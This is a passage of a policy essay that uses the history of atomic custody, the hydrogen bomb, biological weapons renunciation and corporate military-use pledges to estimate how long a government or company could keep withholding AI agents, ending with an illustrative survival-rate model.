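Truman's refusal is the best evidence from the atomic program that a government can hold out against its own armed forces. He turned down a unanimous request in the middle of a crisis, less than four months before an election he was widely expected to lose. But he gave up less than it might seem, because no enemy could strike back with atomic bombs. A delay of some days in getting American bombs to their aircraft was therefore tolerable, and the AEC and the services were already practicing an emergency transfer. Forrestal also left thinking that Truman might reconsider after the election.

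Civilian custody of the atomic bombs depended a good deal on Truman's feelings. He had ordered the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he told Lilienthal more than once that he never wanted to do such a thing again. A president who felt differently could legally have transferred the bombs to the military immediately.

### How the armed forces got the bombs

Truman's refusal settled who had legal custody, but soldiers were already taking over the work. At one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, the AEC had eleven people and the military had about 500, who guarded, inspected, maintained and converted the weapons under AEC supervision. All storage sites had followed this arrangement since June 1949. By 1950 the commission had been letting soldiers acquire the necessary skills for two years, so nobody could seriously claim they lacked them.

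Early bombs could be handed over in pieces because the fissionable core was a separate capsule that the crew inserted shortly before use. In June 1950 Truman gave the armed forces 90 bomb assemblies without cores, for training. After North Korea invaded the South later that month, he let them keep more assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The AEC kept the cores in the United States, and fast aircraft were to carry them overseas if war came.

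On April 6, 1951, with Chinese troops fighting in Korea, Truman approved the transfer of a small number of complete weapons, usually given as nine, to the Air Force for storage on Guam. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as AEC chairman, learned of the military's request on his own and telephoned the White House. Truman had already made the decision when he received Dean that afternoon. Dean left with only an impression that the president would consult the AEC before using the bombs. He regarded the transfer as the end of the commission's "civilian responsibility" for part of the war reserve, according to an AEC paper attached to a White House aide's 1961 memo, *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*.

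The transfer affected only a few bombs, but after it the two sides argued about how many the military should have. In September 1952 Truman accepted that the Defense Department should hold all weapons stored abroad and as many at home as it needed to be ready. In June 1953 his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, approved supplying cores to match the assemblies already overseas in places where the United States could decide alone. By October 1954 the department's requests would have given it about 45 percent of the stockpile.

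Wellerstein's *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012) gives figures for the start and end of Eisenhower's presidency, and the Pentagon history covers 1959 and the later years. Some of the figures for what remained with the AEC are calculated from the totals and shares.

| Date | Weapons in the stockpile | Held by the military | Left with the AEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1953 | about 1,000 | a few dozen | nearly all |
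| 1959 | about 12,300 | about 82% | about 2,200 |
| January 1961 | about 18,000 | 90% | about 1,800 |
| Mid-1966 | about 30,000 | about 94% | about 1,800 |
| 1967 | over 30,000 | 100% | none |

The Atomic Energy Commission held more bombs when Eisenhower left office than when he arrived, but its share of the stockpile fell sharply because the stockpile grew eighteenfold and nearly all of the growth went to the military. Civilian control could stop limiting a government AI project in the same way if civilians kept charge of its original agents but each new one went to the army.

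The AEC did win one delay. It objected to giving up hydrogen bombs, and in August 1955 Eisenhower ruled that it should keep custody of any weapon above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, even at military bases or on ships. So the commission sent civilian custodians to live on bomber bases and warships. The Defense Department complained that this slowed everything down, and that a civilian aboard a ship, even with a good cover story, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.

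In the spring of 1956 the AEC satisfied the rule on paper by appointing the commanding officers of the ships and bases as its own custodians. A captain then held the bombs on the commission's behalf and was responsible to it for preventing their misuse, including by himself. That spring Eisenhower also agreed that all finished weapons would pass to the military automatically if one of several senior commanders declared a defense emergency. The AEC's 1961 paper dates the end of any concerted effort to defend civilian control to the same spring.

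In February 1959 Eisenhower gave the Defense Department custody of the large weapons it already had at its bases. By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission was storing its remaining 1,800 bombs at eight military sites. Its custodians there filled 36 positions and cost $293,000 a year, or about $163 a bomb. The commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring the bombs to the Defense Department because he saw no practical purpose in keeping custody of so few. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, ending civilian custody.

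Wellerstein attributes the loss of civilian custody to many small decisions rather than a single change of policy. The Cold War made speed more important, and later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal. Newer bombs also had their cores sealed inside, so a civilian could no longer keep the core while a soldier kept the rest. Wellerstein doesn't blame the technology too much, because designers could have kept the removable core if civilian custody had been the priority. Engineers could likewise keep human approval in an AI system, but those who want speed will be tempted to remove it.

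### The hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light ones, and its builders can make it as powerful as they like by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. American scientists had been thinking about this weapon, which they called the "super", since the war. The question of whether to build it became urgent on September 23, 1949, when Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists and engineers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to develop the super.

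The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on October 30, and none of the eight members present endorsed the plan to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six thought the bomb might become an instrument of genocide and wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought this could work even without inspectors, because the United States would probably detect another country's test. It couldn't count on detecting another country's AI agents.

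The committee was willing to give up the super but wanted to expand the rest of the atomic weapons program. It thought the country might be making too little fissionable material and urged the AEC to study new plants, without rejecting any merely because they were expensive. It also wanted more atomic weapons for the battlefield and closer integration of bombs with the aircraft and missiles that carried them. That integration later helped make separate custody of the bombs impractical. The majority argued that if the Soviet Union built a super and used it, America's large stock of atomic bombs could retaliate about as effectively. By the committee's reckoning, the country would therefore lose fairly little by giving up the super, because it had a good substitute and would soon have more of it.

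The committee recommended some new equipment that could also have served the project it opposed. It called for a reactor program to produce neutrons, and it listed among the possible uses making tritium, a form of hydrogen that a super would almost certainly need. The majority asked the AEC and its contractors to understand that the reactors were not a step toward the super. An AI leader that built ever larger data centers and better tools while promising never to make an agent would be asking people to trust a similar assurance.

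Lilienthal's memorandum *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949) put all five commissioners' positions to Truman. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against development, while Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to try secret talks with Moscow first and go ahead if they failed. Dean wrote that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. Smyth thought a refusal would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. That is a sensible reason to begin with restraint, but it also helps explain why restraint often doesn't last, because a president who refuses can face the same question again the next year, while agreeing usually settles it.

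Congress pressed for the bomb. Members of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited the laboratories and came back enthusiastic for an immediate program at the highest priority. The committee's chairman, Senator McMahon, had written the law that put atomic energy under civilian control, which shows that someone could strongly favor civilian control without wanting restraint.

On January 31, 1950, about four months after announcing the Soviet test, Truman directed the AEC "to continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman Library, 1950). The wording made a new commitment sound like existing work. He said the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy, and there has never been one.

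### Restraint, or no workable design?

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons and didn't build a hydrogen bomb. Calling this four years of restraint by a state with a clear lead would probably be too generous, because nobody in 1949 knew how to make the weapon work. The General Advisory Committee called the design vague, thought many tests might be necessary, and gave a concentrated effort a better than even chance of success within five years. The AEC's memorandum gave three years as the minimum.

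Later events support the doubters. Calculations in 1950 showed that the existing hydrogen bomb design would need far more tritium than anyone had hoped and would probably fail to ignite. Early in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach, and the first full test succeeded in November 1952, two years and nine months after Truman's statement. An all-out effort in 1946 might have led to the same idea sooner, so the low priority of the earlier work was partly a choice. But the AEC had an ordinary reason for that choice: atomic bombs were scarce and certain to work.

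At the 1954 hearing over his security clearance, Oppenheimer called the hydrogen bomb program of 1949 a "tortured thing", which he said had made it possible to argue that the country shouldn't want the weapon even if it could have it. He said the 1951 design was so technically "sweet" that the argument stopped. If he was right about his colleagues, some of their moral opposition depended on the lack of a workable design.

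The clearest period of restraint was the three months between the committee's report and Truman's statement, and even then he was only considering the policy. Opponents of the hydrogen bomb were helped by the lack of a working design. An AI leader trying to hold back agents in December 2026 would not have that help, because working agents are already on sale.

### The opening to private industry

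The ban on private atomic energy lasted eight years and was partly meant to be temporary from the start. In the 1946 act, Congress found that nobody could yet determine how civilian use of atomic energy would affect society, and it expected to revise the law as people learned more. It also listed stronger competition among private companies as one of the act's aims.

From 1951 the AEC let several groups of manufacturers and electricity companies study its reactor designs. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, Eisenhower offered to share peaceful atomic technology with other countries. Britain was already building a nuclear power station, and in June 1954 a small Soviet reactor began to supply electricity. American officials worried about losing prestige and export markets. Uranium had also become easier to get, after being so scarce in the 1940s that every reactor competed with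 the bomb program for it.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (U.S. Congress, 1954), which Eisenhower signed on August 30, opened by declaring that atomic energy "is capable of application for peaceful as well as military purposes". In *The United States' Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, Holl, Anders and Buck (1985) credit the act with creating a private power industry and allowing closer atomic cooperation with allies. Companies could own reactors under license, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964.

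Companies were surprisingly slow to adopt nuclear power. Many utilities had cheap coal and didn't want to be responsible for an accident that might bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for a single accident to $560 million, of which the government would cover $500 million. The AEC, which had held the monopoly, spent much of the next fifteen years persuading companies to adopt the technology. It also licensed and inspected the reactors it was promoting, until Congress gave that job to a separate agency in the 1970s.

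The US government wanted private reactors at least as much as companies did, for reasons of prestige and foreign policy, which complicates the idea that state projects give way because of market pressure. With AI agents, a government would also face strong pressure from companies, so a ban like the one of 1946 might well last less than eight years.

### Who pressed, and when

The armed forces pressed for custody of atomic weapons from the beginning, but did not get it while the United States was the only country with the bomb. Truman refused them thirteen months before the first Soviet test and gave them their first complete weapons nineteen months after it. The test also led, five months later, to the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. This suggests that a government can hold back as long as it has a clear lead, which is probably partly true. The lead was also shorter than expected.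 In July 1949 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in the middle of 1953.

The Korean War was another change besides the Soviet test. By April 1951 American soldiers were fighting Chinese ones in Korea, whereas the Berlin crisis had involved no combat. Wellerstein argues, according to a review on the Society for U.S. Intellectual History's website, that the Korean War in particular wore down Truman's earlier optimism and sped up the atomic buildup. If so, even a country far ahead of its rivals might abandon a limit in the first war that went badly. A tool-only AI project would face the same danger, in addition to steady military demand for agents in peacetime.

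The change of president made less difference than one might expect, because Truman had already given up the limit on the hydrogen bomb and made the first breach in civilian custody, which Eisenhower then enlarged. Changes in the AEC's leadership may have mattered more. Lilienthal left in February 1950, and the next two chairmen, Dean and Strauss, were the two commissioners who had been willing to build the hydrogen bomb. Yet in December 1954 Strauss tried to keep the weapons already at military bases in AEC custody. An agency will sometimes defend a limit because the limit is part of its job, even under a hawkish chairman. The AEC's defense weakened once it had agreed to so many exceptions that little of that job remained.

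A few limits have lasted. The president still has to authorize any use of nuclear weapons, no American company may own one, and civilians still run the program that designs and builds them. The Obama administration studied moving that program from the Department of Energy to the Pentagon, but the idea raised concern in Congress and elsewhere, according to Arms Control Today's *Civilian Control Of Nuclear Weapons*, and the program stayed where it was. None of these limits stops the armed forces from having the weapons they want. The limits on custody and the hydrogen bomb kept weapons from them, or would have, and neither limit survived.

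### How far bombs resemble agents

The military was the only legal customer for atomic bombs, so Truman had to refuse only a few officials to keep the bombs in civilian hands. AI agents have millions of users, and refusing all of them would be much harder. However, the military was an unusually strong customer, and it had no competition for the president's attention. Requests from many weaker customers might be easier to put off one at a time.

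Custody is also a different kind of limit from a tool-only policy. The AEC and the Pentagon disputed who should hold the bombs, but both accepted that the country would build them in growing numbers. Moving a bomb from civilian to military guards didn't make it more powerful, and soldiers still needed the president's order to use it. The decision on the hydrogen bomb and the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 are closer to a tool-only policy because each concerned a type of weapon. Custody is a better comparison for a narrower arrangement in which a civilian office runs the state's AI agents and the army has to ask for them.

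Even that arrangement would be harder to police than the AEC's. A few custodians can count the bombs in a bunker, but guarding one copy of a piece of software doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. In 1947 the United States would have needed weeks to prepare an atomic attack, so keeping the parts apart left time to reconsider. Turning an AI tool into an agent takes too little time to allow the same delay.

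The largest gap in the comparison is that no private company owned atomic bombs in the same years, with the same rival and the same war. The history shows how a state lost its limits, but not whether a company would have kept them longer. A company would have had to satisfy shareholders, but the president could have requisitioned its bombs at any time, so its own policy might not have mattered for long.

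The chemical company Du Pont is the closest this history comes to a test of whether a private company could hold back. It built and ran the wartime plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It didn't want a future in atomic weapons, and in 1946 it handed the plant to General Electric. Four years later, Truman asked Du Pont to build a new complex at Savannah River to make tritium and plutonium for the enlarged weapons program, and it agreed, again for a fee of one dollar.

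## How long governments and companies have kept to their restraints

Governments and companies have promised to hold back several technologies besides atomic weapons. Some of these promises lasted less than two years, and one has lasted 57 years. Whether a government or a company made the promise explains little of the difference. How easily the leader could revoke the promise and how badly it wanted what it had given up seem to matter more.

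### What a new leader can undo

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked dozens of President Biden's orders. One of them was Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, under which developers of the largest AI models had to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump didn't need a vote in Congress. The White House reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House on March 17, in a letter that became *House Document 119-28* (2025).

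Biden's order was a mild restraint, since companies could still train and release their models as long as they reported on them. The Republican Party promised in July 2024 to repeal it, so for its last six months companies knew that an election might end it. A tool-only policy that depended on a president's order would have the same weakness, and suppliers would prepare to sell agents whenever the opposing candidate looked likely to win.

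A US president can't repeal a statute alone. Both houses of Congress have to agree, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a minority can protect a law that no longer has enough support to pass. How much protection a statute gives depends on the country. In Britain, a new government with a large majority can usually repeal its predecessor's laws within a year or so, and a new minister can drop a policy that isn't set in law by writing to the officials who carry it out.

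Treaties are less secure than statutes in American practice, because presidents have withdrawn from them without asking Congress. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defenses since 1972. The treaty ended six months later, after lasting almost thirty years and through the terms of the five presidents who followed Nixon. A president who wants to leave a treaty has to announce it, which gives other governments time to object or build their own weapons. That gives even a president who dislikes the treaty some reason to stay in it.

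Company policies are usually the easiest to change. A chief executive can rewrite the terms of use in an afternoon, and a new owner can replace the chief executive. Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022, and within four weeks the company had stopped enforcing its rules against false claims about Covid-19. A company can make a promise harder to revoke by writing it into its charter or giving outsiders a veto, but companies rarely do this for limits on what they sell.

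### Nixon gives up biological weapons

The longest-lasting restraint in this section began as a presidential decision, which a later president could have reversed as easily as Trump reversed Biden's. The United States had been developing biological weapons since 1943. President Richard Nixon complained in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that when he took office that year, nobody had thoroughly reviewed the policy in more than 15 years. The public was also uneasy. Thousands of sheep had died near an Army test site in Utah in 1968, apparently from nerve gas, and many people objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

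On November 25, 1969, Nixon renounced all biological weapons, including those meant to make people ill without killing them, and limited research to defense. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), required officials to replace the term "chemical and biological warfare" with separate references to a chemical warfare program and a biological research program. Separating the two allowed Nixon to give up biological weapons and still keep chemical weapons, which the armed forces valued more.

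The decision left unclear whether the ban covered toxins, which are poisons that living things make, because the Army could argue that they were chemicals. Nixon added them to the ban in February 1970. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stockpile and turned laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland over to cancer research.

Nixon said publicly that he gave up biological weapons because their effects were unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable. In private, according to his speechwriter William Safire, he said that he didn't need germs as a deterrent because he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave the government another self-interested reason. Poor countries could afford to build biological weapons, so a country that already had nuclear weapons would be better off if nobody worked on biological ones.

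Nixon ended the US biological weapons program just as 25 years of effort had begun to pay off, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the program. In tests over the Pacific in the 1960s, the Army had sprayed germs from aircraft and infected monkeys on barges many miles downwind. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive program. But the armed forces had never come to depend on these weapons, and they already had nuclear weapons that could destroy a city.

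The decision gained legal protection only later. The United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons, in April 1972 and ratified it in January 1975. A 1990 statute made it a crime for Americans to develop or possess them. The policy therefore depended on the president for its first five years. By the end of that period, the weapons were gone and scientists were studying cancer in the old laboratories, so a president who wanted to rebuild the arsenal would have needed years and a great deal of money.

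None of Nixon's nine successors has restarted the program, although the government has not kept to the ban perfectly. The CIA secretly kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, until its director told a Senate committee about it in 1975. In the late 1990s the agency built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study it, and some officials thought the treaty forbade this.

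### The Soviet program after 1972

The Soviet Union, which had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, also signed the convention in April 1972. But sometime between 1969 and 1971, its leaders had already chosen to build a much larger program around genetic engineering, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The work went on for nearly two decades. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and almost 50 other institutes and factories that worked under civilian cover.

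Much of the pressure for the program came from scientists. Until 1964, Soviet leaders had suppressed genetics in favor of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that nobody on the party's Central Committee would pay for ten drugs, but one weapon would get full support. Zilinskas acknowledges that Ovchinnikov may never have said this, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Milton Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the program's most influential supporter. Researchers at a tool-only project who wanted to build agents could create military demand in the same way, by telling generals what the project was failing to give them.

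Ovchinnikov's main ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing program. His opponents in the Defense Ministry thought that biological weapons had achieved little and that the growing nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary. Nixon had reasoned similarly, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case.

Smirnov probably answered that the Americans were lying and had moved their program into companies and universities. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited the former weapons laboratories and complained that he had been shown too little. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the American work continued, so theirs had to as well. The heads of the intelligence services probably knew better, but military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, and generals used the inflated figures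 to get money for weapons they wanted. The United States had let reporters watch it destroy its weapons, but a leader in AI that gave up AI agents would have less to show a suspicious rival.

Soviet planners could also think of uses for biological weapons. Around 1970, the General Staff believed the United States would come out of a nuclear war in better condition than the Soviet Union. Smallpox or plague delivered to a few American cities might kill many of the survivors. Many of the former scientists thought the real target was China, whose huge population could threaten a 4,300-kilometer border. These are educated guesses, because none of the scientists had clearance to see war plans.

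Few people were in a position to object. Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left most of them to the Defense Ministry. The program was more secret than the nuclear one because the treaty was about to make it illegal. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections, which might have exposed the program.

The West learned the full extent of the program from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had broken the treaty and tried to shut it down, but the Defense Ministry kept its institutes running and their work secret. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew the admission and said that the research had always been defensive. A new president can therefore announce a restraint that his own ministry doesn't follow, and a later government can deny the original violation.

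### Why the American promise held

Views about the usefulness of biological weapons partly explain why the United States gave them up and the Soviet Union did not. Both countries had nuclear weapons, and both had officials who thought biological weapons added little to them. The American president agreed with those officials. In the Soviet Union, the program's supporters controlled most of the information about it, and they persuaded a military that wanted almost any new technology the Americans might have. The Soviet military also thought it was behind, while the American military thought it was ahead.

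The American government would have found it harder to cheat on the same scale. A few grams of toxin in a CIA laboratory stayed hidden for five years, but journalists, leakers or annual budget hearings in Congress could have exposed a network of fifty institutes. The Manhattan Project shows that the government could keep a program that large secret during a world war. Doing so over two decades of peace is less likely, especially after Vietnam and Watergate had made Congress suspicious.

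The United States also kept to its restraint when it believed the Soviet Union was cheating. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States soon accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. President Ronald Reagan then expanded most of the armed forces but did not resume making biological weapons. Nuclear weapons still deterred a Soviet attack, whatever biological weapons the Soviet Union was making.

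By then, the United States had unintentionally helped its rival. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something visible in the American program before 1969. American officials had published technical details of the small bombs that spread the germs. A leader that renounces a technology after developing it has already shown others that it works and sometimes how to build it.

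This comparison is discouraging for a tool-only policy. Nixon gave up something his generals could do without, whereas the Pentagon made agents part of its strategy in January 2026. A government AI project would also have researchers eager to build agents, and outsiders could not easily see what it ran. In these respects it would be more like the Soviet program. The best reason for hope is that an American project would still have Congress, courts and a free press around it.

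### Google and OpenAI on military work

In 2018, Google employees protested the company's work on Project Maven, which helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Thousands signed a petition in April and dozens resigned in May, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. Google responded on June 7 by promising not to build AI for weapons. Diane Greene, the head of its cloud business, conceded in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that this meant forgoing some government contracts, but said Google would keep working with the military in other ways.

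Google dropped the pledge on February 4, 2025, along with a similar one about surveillance (Fortune, 2025). Google wrote in *Responsible AI* that billions of people now used AI and that countries were competing to lead in it. It thought democracies should win and that companies should help them protect national security. Google would now assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" instead of refusing outright. Its principles still referred to international law and human rights, but a manager who wants a contract can satisfy this test much more easily than a ban.

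It's hard to tell how much commercial interests drove this decision. By 2025 defense work was worth far more to AI companies than it had been in 2018, and Fortune noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. A sincere change of view about China would have led to the same decision. Demis Hassabis, who had reportedly insisted on a ban on military use when he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, was one of two executives who announced the new principles.

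OpenAI's ban was shorter and looser. Its usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" applications by May 2023, when the company refused to tell The Intercept (2023) how it would respond to interest from American intelligence agencies. The rule may be a few months older, since OpenAI combined its earlier rules into one set on February 15, 2023, according to the changelog in its *Usage Policies* (2025). Despite the ban, the Pentagon was reportedly experimenting with OpenAI's models that year through Microsoft, which sold access to them (Gizmodo, *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*).

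On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed the phrase "military and warfare" from its usage policy in a rewrite that it said would make the policy clearer. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) quoted a spokesperson who said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI had changed the rules to let its work with the Defense Department go ahead.

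OpenAI still prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons, so its restraint had arguably narrowed rather than ended, but it continued to narrow. In February 2026 the company put ChatGPT on the military's AI platform, after months of worrying whether employees would accept it, because the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" (Albergotti, 2026, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*). Later that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he shared Anthropic's objections to mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons (Axios, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*). In about two years, a ban on all military use had become a ban on two kinds of military use. In September The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon had hoped OpenAI would provide models that refused as few requests as possible.

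Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each dropped a pledge under the same person who ran the company when it made the pledge. Sundar Pichai ran Google, Sam Altman ran OpenAI, and Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, which gave up its promise to pause even if other companies did not. These executives had years to learn the drawbacks of their promises. A president often leaves office before learning this, and the successor can reverse the policy without having to explain a change of mind.

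### Face recognition before Clearview

A company can also keep its promise to withhold a technology and still fail to keep it from the public. In May 2011 Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said that the company had built a way to identify people from photographs of their faces but had withheld it because he worried about how people might use it. Facebook built something similar and didn't release it either. The journalist Kashmir Hill later reported that in early 2017 a Facebook engineer demonstrated a phone, strapped to a baseball cap, that spoke the name of whoever he looked at.

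Clearview AI, a small New York start-up, collected billions of photographs from the web, many of them from Facebook, and built an app that could find a stranger's name from a snapshot. The Indiana State Police began using it in early 2019, and hundreds of other police forces had tried it by the time *The New York Times* revealed the company's existence in January 2020. Google and Facebook demanded that Clearview stop taking pictures from their sites, but it had already collected them.

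The two companies had strong commercial reasons to hold back. Both depended on people's willingness to share photographs and personal details, and a scandal over stalkers could have cost them more than the product would earn. Clearview had no such business to protect. The public did benefit from Google's lead, which gave it nearly eight years of relative anonymity.

### Comparing the lengths

Another government restraint ended roughly as planned. On October 17, 2014, the American government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Critics feared that a virus might escape and cause a pandemic. The pause affected 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, though the government later let about half of them continue.

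The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of this research, lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, when a system for reviewing risky proposals one by one replaced it. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) traces the new system to guidance from January 9, 2017, when Barack Obama was still president, so the change of president to Trump wasn't the main cause. Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025, which shows that a restraint can return after it has been lifted.

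The table puts these cases beside two that earlier sections described.

| Restraint | Start | End | Length | Cause of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on private atomic energy | August 1, 1946 | August 30, 1954 | 8.1 years | Congress replaced the law |
| US renunciation of biological weapons | November 25, 1969 | Still in force | 57 years so far | None |
| Soviet promise under the Biological Weapons Convention | April 10, 1972 | Never kept | None | A secret program was already growing |
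| Google's withholding of face recognition | By May 2011 | Still withheld in early 2019, when a rival was selling it | At least 7.7 years | Clearview AI made it less effective |
| US pause on funding gain-of-function research | October 17, 2014 | December 19, 2017 | 3.2 years | Case-by-case review replaced it |
| Google's weapons pledge | June 7, 2018 | February 4, 2025 | 6.7 years | Google cited global competition and national security |
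| OpenAI's ban on military use | By May 2023 | January 10, 2024 | At least 8 months | OpenAI wanted some defense work |
| Anthropic's promise to pause alone | September 2023 | February 2026 | 2.4 years | Anthropic said that rivals weren't pausing |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 30, 2023 | January 20, 2025 | 1.2 years | A new president revoked it |

This list is small and hand-picked, and most of the cases are on it because they are well known. It therefore misses companies that quietly shelved a product for twenty years or dropped a promise nobody had noticed. The restraints also differ in how much they required. Companies could obey Executive Order 14110 by filing reports, while a ban on private reactors closed a whole industry.

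Restraints still in force are also difficult to measure, because their final length is unknown. Leaving them out would make restraints look shorter-lived than they are, but 57 years is only a minimum for the American renunciation. One simple remedy is to add up the years each restraint was in force and divide the number of endings by that total. For Google's and OpenAI's military pledges and Anthropic's promise to pause, this gives three endings in about 9.8 years, or 0.31 a year. For the three American government restraints that ended, it gives three in 12.5 years, or 0.24 a year.

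Adding the biological weapons renunciation cuts the government figure to 0.04 a year, and adding Google's restraint on face recognition cuts the company figure to 0.17. Since a single case can change the figures this much, the list can't show whether governments or companies hold back for longer. Both have kept some restraints for many years and dropped others in less than two years.

### Adding up the pressures

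A simple formula makes it easier to see how the different pressures combine. Let *m*, *d* and *p* be the yearly abandonment rates that come from markets, defense and politics. An abandonment rate is the chance per year that a leader gives up its restraint, given that it has kept it so far. If the rates stay constant, the chance that the restraint is still in force after *t* years is

S(*t*) = exp(−(*m* + *d* + *p*)*t*).

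Suppose the three rates add up to 0.60 per year. The leader then has about a 5 percent chance of giving up in any one month, which is 0.60 divided by 12. Its chance of lasting all twelve months is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54 percent. The exponential function does the same calculation with ever shorter intervals and gives 55 percent. The median length, by which half of such restraints would have ended, is 0.693 divided by the total rate.

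All the rates in this example are invented. Suppose the pressures that could end a company's restraint have rates of 0.40 per year for markets (customers and investors), 0.10 for defense (generals) and 0.10 for politics (elections), and that the rates for a state are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25. Both totals are 0.60, so the state and the company each have a median of about 1.2 years before giving up and a 30 percent chance of lasting two, even though the state faces almost no market pressure.

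Different changes would help the state and the company. If a law or a determined president halved the state's defense rate, the median time it holds back would rise to about 1.5 years and its chance of lasting two years to 41 percent. Halving the company's defense rate would raise its chance only to 33 percent, because the military is not its main problem. Halving its market rate, perhaps with patient investors and fewer computers to pay for, would raise it to 45 percent.

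The rates would probably jump when a rival caught up, as they did when the Soviet atomic test led Truman to approve work on the hydrogen bomb. If a rival catches up after one year and the market and defense rates then double for both leaders, the company's total rises to 1.10 and the state's to 0.95.

| Invented case | Total yearly rate | Median length | Chance of lasting two years |
|---|---|---|---|
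| Company or state, constant rates | 0.60 | 1.2 years | 30% |
| State, defense rate halved | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 41% |
| Company, market rate halved | 0.40 | 1.7 years | 45% |
| Company, rival catches up after one year | 0.60, then 1.10 | 1.1 years | 18% |
| State, rival catches up after one year | 0.60, then 0.95 | 1.1 years | 21% |

The medians hardly change, because almost half of the restraints have already failed by the time the rival arrives. A lead matters more if it keeps the pressure low while it lasts. Suppose the total rate is 0.20 with a clear lead and 2.0 without one. A leader that stays ahead for three years has a 55 percent chance of keeping its restraint for those three years, but only a 7 percent chance of keeping it for four. If the lead lasts one year, the leader has an 11 percent chance of keeping its restraint for two. When the rate rises this sharply after a lead ends,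 the length of the lead matters more than whether a government or a company holds it.

Political risk isn't constant either. A rate of 0.25 a year amounts to a 63 percent chance of abandonment over a four-year presidential term, but most of that risk may fall on the day a new president takes office. A state that adopted its policy just after an inauguration might face almost no political risk for two years, which would raise its chance of lasting that long from 30 to 50 percent. Biden, by contrast, signed his AI order less than fifteen months before the next inauguration.

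The pressures also affect one another. A president who refuses the generals may lower the defense rate but anger Congress, in which case halving *d* would raise *p*. Nobody knows the true rates in advance, so a restraint's survival is some evidence that its rates are low. If half of all restraints were sturdy, with a rate of 0.05, and half were fragile, with a rate of 1.0, 86 percent of the sturdy ones would remain after three years but only 5 percent of the fragile ones. About 95 percent of the survivors would then be sturdy. A tool-only policy would therefore be most likely to collapse in its first few years, unless a rival caught up later.

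## What proposals for national AI projects would build, and what would bind them

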